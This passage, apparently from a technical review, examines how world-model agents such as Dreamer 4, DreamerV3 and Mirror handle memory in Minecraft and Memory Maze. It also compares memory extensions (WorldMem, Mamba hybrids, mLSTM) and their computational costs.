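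None of this extends the model's memory, and the loss may even train it to rely less on earlier frames. Those frames should help most when the current frame is almost pure noise, but the loss gives such cases the lowest weight. Hafner and colleagues chose the weights because very noisy frames provide less to learn from, and they did not test the effect on memory.

Their main measure of video quality could not have detected such an effect. They generated videos of 384 frames, or about 19 seconds, cut them into pieces of 16 frames (0.8 seconds), and compared the pieces with real video. This can reveal images that deteriorate over time, but the pieces are too short to reveal a house that disappears while the player looks away for five seconds.

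### From imitation to imagination

Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft video with recorded mouse and keyboard actions, which OpenAI had collected from paid players for its Video PreTraining (VPT) project. The agent never played the game during training, which had three phases.

1. The tokenizer and the dynamics model learned to predict the recordings.
2. Hafner and colleagues added task inputs to the transformer and trained it to imitate the players' actions, a method called behaviour cloning. It also learned to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. The recordings include a log of game events, which supplied the labels.
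3. The policy then practised in imagination, starting from recorded situations. The researchers froze the transformer and updated only the networks that choose actions and estimate values. A penalty kept the policy close to the one that had learned by imitation.

The images predicted by the world model do not depend on the current task. If they did, the model might learn to predict that diamonds will appear when the task is "mine a diamond", because the players in recordings of that task had found them.

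For the final test, Hafner and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes in new worlds. The agents saw only the screen and used an ordinary mouse and keyboard. Most also received a series of task prompts. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained each of four items.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
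| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 26.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Imitation from the vision-language model Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 46.3% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Imitation from the world model, no prompts | 38.4% | 22.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Imitation from the world model | 89.4% | 62.9% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Full Dreamer 4 | 90.1% | 66.7% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Imagined practice raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and, in successful episodes, reduced the average time to obtain one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The 0.7% success rate for diamonds is less precise because it represents seven episodes out of 1,000, but no other agent in the comparison found any.

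The largest drop comes at the last step, where only about one in 40 of the episodes with an iron pickaxe also produced a diamond, even though an average of more than 45 minutes remained. A longer memory might help an agent avoid searching the same tunnels twice. But a shortage of examples could also explain the drop, because few recordings reach that stage. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided much of the same dataset into subtasks for a later agent. They found 153 hours of footage for mining cobblestone and only 9.5 hours for diamonds.

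### A human player inside the model

Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model without its agent. A human player used a mouse and keyboard to attempt 16 tasks inside the model, which generated every frame. The tasks included digging a pit, building a wall, riding a boat, and looking away from objects and back. The player attempted the same tasks in earlier Minecraft models.

| World model | Parameters | Context | Tasks completed |
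|---|---|---|---|
| MineWorld | 1.2 billion | 0.8 seconds | not tested |
| Lucid-v1 | 1.1 billion | 1.0 second | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (small) | 500 million | 1.6 seconds | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | unknown | 1.6 seconds | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 2 billion | 9.6 seconds | 14 of 16 |

MineWorld generated two frames per second, too slow for a person to play. Dreamer 4 generated 21 frames per second on a single GPU, after a series of changes to speed it up.

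Dreamer 4's window is at least six times as long as the other models' windows, but that may not be the main reason for its success. After the player placed a few blocks, the large Oasis model soon filled the scene with structures the player had never built. Lucid-v1 ignored some actions. Both models failed to predict what an action does, which can happen even while everything relevant is still in view.

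Most of the tasks also required little long-range memory. They took hundreds of actions, so many of them must have lasted longer than 9.6 seconds. But a player building a wall usually keeps looking at it, so each new frame shows the blocks again. Looking away and back tests memory more directly, but only if the original view has left the window before the player looks back. A task that required the player to walk away for a minute and then return would meet that condition.

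Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that the model stays consistent only within its 9.6-second context. Beyond that, it can generate a convincing landscape that differs from the one the player left.

The Dreamer 4 paper also reports that inventory items are sometimes unclear or change over time. Forgetting could be the cause if a player reopens the inventory long after closing it. If an item changes while the inventory is open, drift is more likely. The detail may also have been lost when the frame was compressed. Ryu and colleagues found this problem in their own agent's image encoder, which blurred the small numbers next to items or turned them into different digits. They enlarged the row of items at the bottom of the screen to make the numbers easier to preserve. Dreamer 4 uses a different encoder, so its errors may have another cause.

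### Ten seconds of context in a 20-minute task

In its successful episodes, Dreamer 4 took an average of 20.7 minutes to find a diamond, about 130 times the length of its context window. By the time the agent reaches the diamonds, it can no longer directly access the frames in which it cut wood, made its first tools or entered the mine.

The screen partly makes up for this, because an agent that sees an iron pickaxe in its hand does not need to remember making it. Minecraft always shows the player's health, food and a row of carried items, and the agent can open its inventory to see the rest. Dreamer 4 can often read the item counts from the image, though unlike DreamerV3 it does not receive them as separate numbers.

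The task prompts supply much of the remaining information that the ten-second window leaves out. During the test, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of 25 prompts, most of which specify a number of items or actions. The list begins with mining ten logs and crafting 20 planks, and ends with mining diamonds. The agent can identify its current stage from the prompt, so it does not have to remember the completed stages or work out the plan itself.

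The list also avoids the need to return to earlier places. It includes wood only once, at the beginning, so the agent should have enough for later tools. It includes a new crafting table three times, before the wooden pickaxe, the stone pickaxe and the furnace, so Dreamer 4 can build one wherever it is instead of remembering where the first table was and walking back to it.

In the results table, the agent that learned by imitation from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes without the prompts and 16.9% with them. Memory of past progress probably explains only part of the difference. The people in the recordings were not always looking for diamonds, so an agent that imitates them without a prompt may pursue something else.

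Ryu and colleagues point out that Dreamer 4's published description does not explain how the system decides that a subtask is complete and the next prompt should begin. Some prompts require the agent to use a pickaxe, which an inventory count cannot confirm. The system may therefore track progress using other information from the game, in addition to what the agent sees.

Like Crafter, Minecraft contains a long task that the agent can complete in short pieces. In Memory Maze, by contrast, nothing on the screen shows where the red object is, and the agent can't build a new one. Dreamer 4's success in collecting diamonds therefore does not imply that it would do well in the largest maze. Hafner and colleagues name short memory as one of the main ways their model fails to match the real game, and suggest adding a long-term memory.

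### Why this is not a test of recurrence against attention

DreamerV3 found diamonds in 0.4% of episodes and Dreamer 4 in 0.7%. The two experiments have little in common apart from the game and the goal, so the difference may not be due to the transformer.

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Recurrent (RSSM) | Transformer, 192-frame window |
| Parameters | 200 million | 2 billion |
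| Experience | 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of recorded human play |
| World model objective | Reconstruct the inputs and predict the next latent | Remove noise from compressed frames |
| Images | 64 × 64 | 360 × 640 |
| Other inputs | Inventory, largest counts, equipped item, health, hunger, breath | Task prompt |
| Crafting | One action | Menus and mouse |
| Breaking blocks | Faster than normal | Normal speed |
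| Policy learning | From rewards alone | Imitation, then imagined practice |
| Episode length | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |

Some of these differences, such as the simpler actions and the inventory counts, favour DreamerV3, while others, including the human examples, the larger model and the prompts, favour Dreamer 4. The two final scores are not enough to separate their effects.

The rules for ending an episode can also greatly change an agent's score. DreamerV3's episodes end at the first death, while Dreamer 4's test lets the agent return to the game after dying. Ryu and colleagues scored their own agent, Mirror, under both sets of rules without changing its memory. It made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of 60-minute episodes, but in 8.6% when they cut the same episodes off at 30 minutes or the first death.

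The two designs also differ in how far back they could remember. DreamerV3's recurrent state could carry a fact through a whole 30-minute episode, but its 64-step training sequences cover only 3.2 seconds. Dreamer 4 trains on sequences of up to 256 frames, or 12.8 seconds, but it can directly access only the last 9.6 seconds. Its advantage over DreamerV3 is therefore clearest for events from the last few seconds. For events from several minutes ago, the RSSM at least has a way to retain information, although the Memory Maze results give little reason to expect it to do so reliably.

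None of the agents Hafner and colleagues compared in the diamond test used an RSSM. A fairer experiment would train a recurrent model and a transformer on the same recordings, with the same tokenizer, prompts and policy training. Both models could then predict a place the player left 5, 20 or 60 seconds earlier. Changing only the length of Dreamer 4's window would also help. If the agent found as many diamonds with a two-second window, its longer memory could not be the reason for its success.

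*Embodied Graph* (2026) uses DreamerV3 as a baseline in Minecraft and measures prediction errors over up to 500 imagined steps. Each rollout starts from a state the model computed from real observations. Measuring these errors tests long predictions more directly than counting diamonds does, but it mainly captures drift rather than forgetting.

### More diamonds with a similar window

Mirror, an agent that Ryu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, was trained on recorded human play and actions. It found diamonds in 5.5% of its episodes (7 of 128), nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate of 0.7% (7 of 1,000). Mirror's sample was smaller, but the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

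In Mirror, a video model generates the next 1.6 seconds of what a good player would see, and a second network infers the actions that would produce that video. The agent then makes a new plan from the frames it has observed, so errors in one imagined plan do not carry over into the next.

A longer context window probably does not explain the improvement. When Mirror makes a plan, it attends directly to the last eight seconds of play, slightly less than Dreamer 4's 9.6 seconds. Each of those frames could attend to the 12 seconds before it, so some older information may reach the plan indirectly. But Mirror's video model has 14 billion parameters and was pretrained on large amounts of other video, which may matter more.

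Mirror also relies on a subtask planner outside the network, which selects one of 16 subtasks based on the agent's inventory, its health, and whether a menu is open. Ryu and colleagues found that Mirror could not complete the hour-long diamond task without the planner, although the video model alone could complete some tasks of three to five minutes. The planner has the agent pick up its crafting table after each use because it keeps no record of where things are and so cannot determine whether an earlier table is still nearby.

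Ryu and colleagues did find signs that memory within a few minutes of play is useful. With a short context, their video model often repeated failed behaviour, whereas a longer context allowed it to change its approach. They also placed the agent in the middle of a lava lake and returned it to the start whenever it died. It escaped in only 3% of attempts when they erased its history after each death. When they kept the history, it escaped more often and began to favour certain directions. Keeping the history gave no comparable benefit to a VPT agent trained by imitation.

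## Giving a transformer memory beyond its window

Suppose a player in a generated Minecraft world turns away from a house and turns back 15 seconds later. A model with a window of less than ten seconds, such as Dreamer 4, can no longer attend to any frame that shows the house, so it may generate a hill in its place. *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models* (Po, Nitzan et al., 2025) describes the same failure in other video models, where the whole environment can change after a player looks right and then left.

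A longer window would help, but it slows training and generation. Researchers have therefore kept the window short and given the model another way to access old information.

### Retrieving frames by position and viewing direction

One option is to store old frames and show the model the relevant ones. *WorldMem* (Xiao, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a system built on the Minecraft model Oasis, has a window of only eight frames. Its memory bank holds every earlier frame in compressed form, along with the time and the camera's pose (three coordinates and two viewing angles). Before generating a new frame, the system searches the bank for relevant ones.

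1. It scatters 10,000 random points within 30 metres of the camera. For each stored frame $i$, it computes the fraction $o_i$ of these points that lie in both the stored and the current field of view.
2. It subtracts a small penalty for age. With $t_i$ for the time of the stored frame and $t_c$ for the current time, the score is

$$\alpha_i = o_i - 0.2\,\frac{|t_i - t_c|}{t_c}.$$

3. It takes the frame with the highest score, discards any that are nearly identical to it, and repeats this until it has eight.
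4. Attention layers read these eight frames, together with the pose and time of each one relative to the current frame.

Xiao and colleagues filled the memory bank with 600 recorded frames, had the model generate the next 100, and compared these with the true continuation. Over 300 videos, the PSNR was 23.98 with the memory and 17.32 without it, which corresponds to the memory cutting the squared pixel error to about a fifth. With randomly chosen memory frames, the PSNR was 18.32, so most of the gain came from finding the right frames. Retrieving 16 frames worked less well than retrieving eight.

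The timestamps help when the world changes. In 100 videos where the player placed objects, they raised the PSNR from 23.17 to 25.12, because the model could distinguish views from before and after the change. They may matter less in other settings. *Memorizon* (2026) stores each frame with a camera pose but no age, and reports no clear gain from numbering the frames in time order.

WorldMem needs the camera's pose (its position and direction) to retrieve the right frames. In the main tests, the game supplied the exact pose. Xiao and colleagues also trained a small network to predict each pose from the previous image, the previous pose and the next action. With predicted poses, the PSNR fell from 25.32 to 23.13. The size of this drop is uncertain, because the main results give 23.98 for what appears to be the same model with exact poses. Over a longer session, errors in the predicted pose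 could build up until the system retrieves frames from the wrong place.

The overlap calculation also ignores walls and other obstacles, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when something blocks the view. In Memory Maze, a frame from the next room could overlap almost perfectly with the current view but show only the other side of a wall. *Memory Forcing* (2025), which presents a competing method, reports that WorldMem produces inaccurate and unstable images when it returns to earlier places in Minecraft.

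Some designs don't need the camera's pose. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps a frame as a landmark when its attention keys differ sharply from the previous frame's, a sign that the camera has entered a new scene. But the method stores a fixed number of landmarks, and once it reaches that number, each new one replaces the oldest.

### A recurrent path beside the window

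Po and colleagues' model combines attention over a few recent frames with Mamba, a relative of S4, instead of storing old frames. An S4 layer applies the same matrices at every step, whereas Mamba computes them from the current input, so it can learn to store one input and ignore another.

Mamba reads tokens one at a time, so adding it to a video model requires choosing an order for the tokens, which form a grid in each frame. If Mamba reads a whole frame before starting the next, successive views of the same spot are a whole frame's worth of tokens apart. Po and colleagues divided the picture into blocks and ran a separate scan through time for each. This brings successive views closer together and gives each block its own hidden state. Information cannot pass between blocks within a scan, so they used different block sizes in different layers.

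Po and colleagues also left a random number of early frames free of noise during training. Neighbouring frames usually contain enough information to remove the noise from a frame, so a diffusion model may not learn to use older ones. Keeping the early frames clean sometimes made a distant frame more useful than a noisy recent one. Without this change, the PSNR in one of their maze tests fell from 28.2 to 25.3.

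The table shows two tests in Memory Maze. In the first, the model observes 400 frames and then generates 400 more while the agent retraces its path, so the last frame should match one from about 800 steps earlier. In the second, the model observes 576 frames, and the agent then continues along a random path for 224 more frames.

| Model | PSNR, retracing the path | PSNR, continuing the path |
|---|---|---|
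| Transformer, 192-frame context | 26.4 | 27.1 |
| Mamba alone | 20.4 | 26.4 |
| Mamba and local attention, ordinary scan | 19.3 | 27.5 |
| Mamba and local attention, block-wise scan | 30.8 | 28.2 |
| Transformer, full history | 32.6 | 28.8 |

The block-wise hybrid came close to the transformer with the full history and clearly beat the one with a 192-frame context, which is also the length of Dreamer 4's window. But adding recurrence is not enough by itself, since the hybrid with an ordinary scan did much worse than the short-context transformer when retracing the path.

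All the models in this comparison received the agent's position as an input, so they avoided the problem that made the transformer fail in Deng and colleagues' shortest hallway, where it lost track of the agent. Po and colleagues also acknowledge that their model cannot make effective use of memories from further back than the length of its training sequences.

*StateSpaceDiffuser* (Savov, Kazemi et al., 2025) added Mamba to DIAMOND, a diffusion model that did well on Atari. DIAMOND uses a convolutional network instead of a transformer, but it takes only four frames as input, so it also cannot remember anything earlier. In the combined model, Mamba processes the whole history of frames and actions, without needing pose information, and its output guides the diffusion model.

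In a 2D maze, Savov and colleagues had an agent walk out and back over 50 steps. For the final frame, the PSNR was 25.15 for DIAMOND, 32.44 for Mamba with a simple image decoder, and 39.32 for DIAMOND and Mamba combined. The models predicted each frame from the true previous ones, so drift cannot explain the differences. When the researchers replaced Mamba's output with zeros in a 16-step version, the combined model's PSNR fell from 40.55 to 20.95, so it evidently relied on Mamba's memory.

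The advantage was smaller in the 3D shooter Counter-Strike, where the combined model had to continue from its own predictions. Twelve people judged whether its images or DIAMOND's were closer to the ground truth. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 meant no preference, it scored 0.24 on the 17th and final frame.

### Twenty combinations in one transformer

These systems differ in so many ways that their scores can't show which kind of memory works best. In *On Memory*, first released in December 2025 and later revised, Laird and Clark made a more direct comparison. They added different memories to the same four-layer transformer with a nine-frame context. The revised version covers four ways of storing the past:

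- a cache of the representations of the last ten frames
- a Mamba layer, which compresses the past into a hidden state
- Titans, a small network whose weights change as the sequence unfolds, with larger changes for surprising inputs (a relative of the learning during an episode that Burchi and colleagues tested)
- an mLSTM, a newer form of LSTM that stores the past in a matrix

At each step, the mLSTM computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, as attention does, and adds their product to its matrix $M_t$. A query $q$ then reads the matrix:

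$$
M_t = f_t M_{t-1} + i_t\, v_t k_t^\top, \qquad
M_t q = \sum_{j \le t}\Big(\prod_{l=j+1}^{t} f_l\Big)\, i_j\,(k_j \cdot q)\, v_j
$$

The input gate $i_t$ controls how strongly the new pair enters, and the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old matrix remains. Querying the matrix returns a weighted sum of past values, with more weight on values whose keys better match the query. This resembles attention, except that old values usually fade and all values share one matrix of fixed size.

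Laird and Clark combined each memory with five ways of returning it to the transformer. They placed it before the input tokens (prepending), added it to the transformer's activations, read it through a separate attention step, used it to adjust the normalisation, or used it to adjust the queries and keys.

The recall task is the two-room test described earlier, here with 10, 20 or 50 imagined steps. After observing a sequence, the model has to imagine it from nine initial frames, the actions and the agent's pose. The table shows structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of image quality that equals 1 for identical images, averaged over three training runs.

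| Memory | How it returns | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.703 | 0.653 | 0.539 |
| Cache | Prepended | 0.736 | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Mamba | Prepended | 0.694 | 0.566 | 0.464 |
| Mamba | Adjusts queries and keys | 0.709 | 0.644 | 0.583 |
| Titans | Prepended | 0.710 | 0.633 | 0.550 |
| mLSTM | Prepended | 0.783 | 0.665 | 0.504 |
| mLSTM | Added | 0.760 | 0.699 | 0.584 |

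The mLSTM did best. Prepending its memory gave the best images at 10 steps, with about half the squared pixel error of the plain transformer, but gave worse ones than the plain transformer at 50. Adding the memory to the activations worked better over the longer sequences.

The evidence for this ranking is fairly weak. Standard errors reach 0.06, and only the mLSTM's lead at 10 steps is clearly larger than the variation between runs. At 20 steps, just four of the 20 combinations had a higher SSIM than the transformer without memory. *Memory Tax* (2026) reports similar signs in other world models and suggests that extra memory operations can introduce losses that offset their benefits.

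Laird and Clark did not expect a compressed memory to beat a cache of uncompressed frames. However, their cache held only ten frames, too few to cover a sequence of 20 or 50. In the first version of the paper, which did not include the mLSTM, the cache with prepending came first at 10 steps, with an SSIM of 0.820 compared with 0.700 for the plain transformer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that compression works better than direct access to the full past.

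It is also unclear what the task measures. In the main text, the memory reads the whole sequence during the first phase, but in an appendix that phase lasts only nine frames. If the appendix is right, the model had to predict frames it had never seen, and the scores are weak evidence of recall. Even if the main text is right, the models trained on windows of only ten frames, and gradients stopped at each window boundary.

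### Better video and higher reward

The results so far concern video, but *EDELINE* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained agents as well. It also adds Mamba to DIAMOND and uses the same hidden state to predict the image, the reward and the end of the episode.

In one example from a small grid maze, the agent turned left four times and then stood still for four steps. DIAMOND's window then contained only the idle frames, and the model predicted a key that did not exist. EDELINE predicted the scene correctly. In two such mazes, agents trained with EDELINE came close to the best possible return, while DIAMOND's agents fell short. This is direct evidence that a recurrent path can raise reward, although the model only had to retain information beyond a four-frame window, not for hundreds of steps.

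EDELINE also averaged 187% on Atari 100k, above DIAMOND's 146% and TWISTER's 162%. Memory may have contributed little to this, because Lee and colleagues also rebalanced the parts of the loss, a change that raised DreamerV3's score in *HarmonyDream* without any new memory. In the published version, they also report gains in Crafter and the 3D shooter ViZDoom.

EDELINE's actor chooses actions from the predicted frames, not from Mamba's hidden state. The added memory therefore helps the actor mainly by making the imagined rollouts it trains on more accurate. In R2I, the policy can take the world model's hidden state directly as input.

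*Mem-World* (2026) runs existing robot policies inside a world model and compares their success rates with those on a real robot. The correlation was 0.97 for Mem-World and 0.85 for Ctrl-World, a model with a simpler memory. In one task, Ctrl-World distorted a fork so badly that the policy could not pick it up. A better memory can make a world model more reliable for evaluating policies, but the test doesn't show whether a policy trained inside the model would improve.

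The video results are even weaker evidence that an agent would get more reward. Better image prediction may not lead to higher reward, since R2I scored far higher than DreamerV3 in the largest Memory Maze even though its predicted images were worse. Po and colleagues' model, Laird and Clark's transformer and WorldMem also received position or pose as an input, which agents in Memory Maze do not get.

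### Recurrence returns

Researchers began using transformers in world models partly to avoid compressing the past into a single recurrent state, but several methods for extending memory beyond the transformer's short window add such a state back.

The new recurrent layers differ from the old GRU, however. Mamba's gates depend on the input and not on the previous state, so it can train in parallel, as S4 does. The mLSTM also matches queries with keys, as attention does.

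A hybrid model uses attention for exact detail from recent frames and a recurrent state to summarize older ones. The state stays the same size however long the episode lasts, but the summary can lose details. WorldMem avoids this by storing the frames themselves, but its memory bank keeps growing. *Composition of Memory Experts for Diffusion World Models* combines separate models for recent frames, the layout of the space, and a longer history that is stored in network weights during use.

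In Po and colleagues' maze tests, the transformer with the full history still made the most accurate predictions. The argument for bringing back recurrence therefore depends more on the computation it saves over full attention than on evidence that a recurrent state remembers better.

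## What a longer memory costs in computation

A recurrent state takes the same storage however long the episode lasts, while a transformer needs more storage for each past step it can look up. How much this matters depends on whether the agent is training on recorded sequences, acting one step at a time, or imagining many short rollouts. No backbone needs the least computation for all three.

### How the cost grows with the history

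Samsami and colleagues compared how each backbone's computation grows with the sequence length $L$ and the imagination horizon $H$. They assumed that attention reprocesses the whole history at every step. The second row of the table corrects this by assuming that the model stores (caches) its earlier results. The entries ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

| Backbone | Training on a sequence | One acting step | One imagined step | Parallel training |
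|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, recomputed each time | $L^2$ | $L^2$ | $(L+H)^2$ | Yes |
| Attention with a cache | $L^2$ | $L$ | $L+H$ | Yes |
| Recurrent network | $L$ | 1 | 1 | No |
| Structured state-space layer, convolution | $L$ | 1 | $L$ | Yes |
| Structured state-space layer, parallel scan | $L$ | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Caching works because the keys and values of past steps do not change when a new step arrives. The model computes one new query, key and value, then compares the query with the stored keys. After 1,000 steps, this takes about 1,000 comparisons per layer, whereas recomputing everything takes about 500,000. Training remains quadratic in sequence length because every step attends to all the earlier ones.

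The recurrent network and the parallel scan have the same entry for training, but a GRU must make 1,024 updates one after another, which leaves much of a GPU idle, while the scan needs only ten rounds. The convolution does not keep the hidden state at every step, so a rollout that starts in the middle of a sequence must first process the earlier steps again.

Constant factors also matter. A GRU with 2,048 units and dense weights needs about $3 \times 2{,}048^2 \approx 12.6$ million multiplications per step for its recurrent weights. A four-layer transformer of width 512, with feedforward layers of the usual size, needs the same number for its weights, $4 \times 12 \times 512^2$. Attending to 1,000 cached steps adds about 4.1 million, roughly a third of that number. Attention needs more multiplications than the weights only after 3,072 steps, so arithmetic is not the main obstacle for histories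 of around 1,000 steps.

A larger recurrent state also needs more weights. With dense weights, the 8,192 recurrent units of DreamerV3's default model would need about 201 million recurrent weights, as many as the entire model has. Hafner and colleagues avoided this by dividing the units into eight blocks, which reduces the number to about 25 million.

### An example of cache size

The following example is illustrative and does not describe a published agent. Suppose a transformer has four layers of width 512, represents each frame with one token, and stores each number in two bytes. One step then takes

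$$
4\ \text{layers} \times 2\ \text{(key and value)} \times 512 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 8{,}192\ \text{bytes},
$$

or about 8 kB. A history of 1,000 steps takes about 8 MB, which is no problem for an agent that is acting in one environment. Even a full episode in the largest Memory Maze would take only 33 MB.

Imagination multiplies this memory use because a standard DreamerV3 batch starts 1,024 rollouts. If each rollout keeps its own copy of the history, the caches take 8.4 GB, about 2,000 times as much as the same number of recurrent states.

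Most of those copies are unnecessary, because the 1,024 rollouts come from 16 recorded sequences, and rollouts from the same sequence have the same past up to the point where they start. The model can store each of the 16 histories once, which takes 131 MB in total. Each rollout needs its own storage only for its 15 imagined steps, which adds 126 MB across all rollouts.

| What the model stores for 1,024 rollouts | Memory |
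|---|---|
| Recurrent states of 2,048 numbers | 4 MB |
| Separate 1,000-step caches | 8.4 GB |
| Shared 1,000-step caches | 0.26 GB |
| Shared caches with 256 tokens per frame | 66 GB |

Sharing caches reduces storage but not arithmetic, since every rollout still has to compare its queries with the whole history. Storage also depends heavily on how many tokens the encoder produces per frame. With 256, the number Dreamer 4 uses, even shared caches would no longer fit on a GPU with 40 GB of memory (last row).

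Structured state-space layers avoid a growing cache, but their fixed state can be large. S4WM's hidden states contain roughly 393,000 numbers, which would take as much space as 96 cached steps of the example transformer. Storing these states for 1,024 rollouts would take 0.8 GB, more than the shared caches. R2I's hidden state contains 2,560 numbers and takes less space than a single cached step.

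### Measured speeds

Deng and colleagues measured the speed of their three world models on one RTX A6000 GPU. For training, they used batches of eight sequences of 1,000 steps. S4WM trained fastest, followed by the transformer. The RSSM was much slower than both but used the least memory during training.

The speed ranking changed in imagination, where the RSSM produced about ten times as many frames per second as either S4WM or the transformer. In this test, each model received 500 steps of context and generated 500 more, for 64 sequences at a time. S4WM also updates a fixed-size state at each step, but Deng and colleagues attribute its lower speed to having to run through several layers with small feedforward networks between them. The transformer also has many layers to run in order, 12 in the 3D tests. Longer caches slowed its training and imagination further, so the 512-step cache that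 improved its recall also made it slower.

All three models used similar amounts of memory during imagination, but this may not hold for agents. The test decoded every imagined image, and the decoder used most of the memory. A Dreamer agent imagines without decoding images, so the cache would make up a larger share of its memory use.

Samsami and colleagues report that R2I runs up to nine times faster than DreamerV3. This is compatible with the RSSM's tenfold lead over S4WM in imagination because R2I and S4WM are different designs. R2I has five state-space layers, while S4WM has 12. R2I also uses diagonal matrices, because imagined steps took two to three times as long with the more complex matrices of the original S4. Its parallel scan speeds up training on long sequences, where a GRU is slowest.

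In Memory Maze, R2I ran on two A100 GPUs and processed about 350 environment steps per second, with one training update for every 82 steps. At that rate, 400 million steps take about 13 days. R2I passed the human score after 0.6 days in the smallest maze, 2.2 days in the next largest and 6.9 days in the 13 × 13 maze.

Limited computer memory reduced how much the TransDreamer agent could practise, because Chen and colleagues could not start a rollout from every state in a batch, as Dreamer does. On Atari and the simulated control tasks, they used three rollouts per training sample. With DreamerV3's batch of 16 sequences, that would mean 48 rollouts instead of 1,024.

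Shared caches might have eased this limit but would not have removed it, because each rollout still needs its own storage for the steps it imagines. In Hidden Order Discovery, where rollouts ran to the end of the episode, there could be almost 100 of these steps. An agent that trains its actor by sending gradients back through the imagined steps must also store intermediate results for each step, which the cache example does not include.

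### How Dreamer 4 became fast enough

Dreamer 4 generates far more data per frame than these models. Hafner and colleagues started with a standard video transformer that produced 0.8 frames per second on one H100 GPU, and they needed 20 to match Minecraft's speed. The table shows the effect of their changes, each added to the previous ones. A lower Fréchet video distance (FVD) means better video.

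| Change | Seconds per training step | Frames per second | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 64 passes per frame | 9.8 | 0.8 | 306 |
| Four passes per frame | 9.8 | 9.1 | 875 |
| Training for large denoising steps | 9.8 | 9.1 | 329 |
| Clean-frame prediction and new loss | 9.8 | 9.1 | 102 |
| Alternating short and long sequences | 1.5 | 9.1 | 80 |
| Attention over time in every fourth layer | 0.6 | 18.9 | 70 |
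| Shared keys and values | 0.5 | 23.2 | 71 |
| Separate attention over time and space | 0.4 | 30.1 | 91 |
| Extra learned tokens (registers) | 0.5 | 28.9 | 91 |
| 256 tokens per frame instead of 64 | 1.7 | 21.4 | 57 |

The largest gain in speed came from reducing the number of passes, which has nothing to do with memory. Four of the other changes make a long context cheaper:

- **Alternating sequence lengths:** The model trains mostly on short sequences and only occasionally on long ones. The long ones must exceed the context window, because otherwise the model gets used to always seeing the start of a video at the beginning of its context.
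- **Attention over time in every fourth layer:** The other layers look only at the current frame, so they don't need to keep keys and values from earlier frames. This cuts the cache to about a quarter.
- **Shared keys and values:** In grouped-query attention, several queries use the same key and value, which shrinks the cache again.
- **Separate attention over time and space:** A token looks back only at tokens in the same position in earlier frames. With 64 tokens per frame and a 192-frame window, it makes 192 comparisons instead of 12,288. The cache stays the same size.

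The smaller cache improves speed as well as storage. Hafner and colleagues point out that a model with a long context has to read its cache from memory for each new frame, and the speed of that reading limits how fast the model can generate video.

Some of the improvement in FVD may come from extra training, because every version trained for 48 hours and faster versions completed more updates. Forty-eight hours allows about 18,000 updates at 9.8 seconds per step and 288,000 at 0.6 seconds. The clips are also too short for FVD to show whether the faster attention made the model forget more.

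Hafner and colleagues gave up part of the speed they had gained to use more tokens per frame. This lowered the frame rate from 28.9 to 21.4 frames per second but gave the best video quality. They could have used that computation for a longer window instead, so there is a tradeoff between detail within each frame and memory.

### Which cost limits which agent

For a small agent that learns by playing, generating imagined steps takes the largest share of computation. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 trained on 32 replayed steps for every new one. Over 100 million new steps, it made about 3.1 million updates and imagined 48 billion steps. The run took 8.9 days on a single A100, so the model imagined about 62,000 steps per second on average, alongside the rest of its training.

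A single stream at Dreamer 4's speed would need about 71 years to produce that many steps. Running many streams at once would shorten this considerably, but the difference explains why a small recurrent model remains attractive. Hafner and colleagues describe the RSSM as lightweight and very efficient to run, but hard to scale to diverse data. The Atari transformers limit their computation by using short windows.

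When episodes are long and each frame is one compact latent, training on long sequences becomes the harder problem. A GRU is slowest in this case, while R2I's parallel scan is well suited to it.

Attention over the full history may also be feasible in Memory Maze, where cache size alone is not a good reason to rule it out. Suppose the example transformer trained on four complete episodes from the largest maze and started a rollout from each of their 16,000 steps. If the rollouts shared their histories, the cache would take about 2.1 GB, nearly all of it for the imagined steps. Training would need additional memory, and Samsami and colleagues warn that even optimised transformers can become unstable on long sequences.

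Dreamer 4, a large model that learns from recorded video, has 2 billion parameters, 1.6 billion of them in the dynamics model. It trained on 256 to 1,024 TPU v5p chips, with one sequence per chip. One day of training on 256 chips uses 256 chip-days, while DreamerV3's whole Minecraft run used 8.9 GPU-days. The chips are not equivalent, and Dreamer 4's larger model and more detailed images also account for part of the difference.

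Such a model requires too much computation to generate imagined rollouts as freely as DreamerV3 does. Hafner and colleagues started only one rollout from each recorded context, partly to save memory and partly to make the training data more varied. Training the whole transformer on these rollouts, instead of keeping it frozen, helped only slightly and took more computation. The policy had already learned from human play, so it probably needed less training on imagined rollouts than one trained from scratch.

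A longer window would increase these requirements. With 256 tokens per frame, the example transformer needs about 0.4 GB to store Dreamer 4's 9.6 seconds of context. Storing the 20 minutes it takes to find a diamond would require 50 GB for a single rollout, or about 13 GB if only one of the four layers used attention over time.
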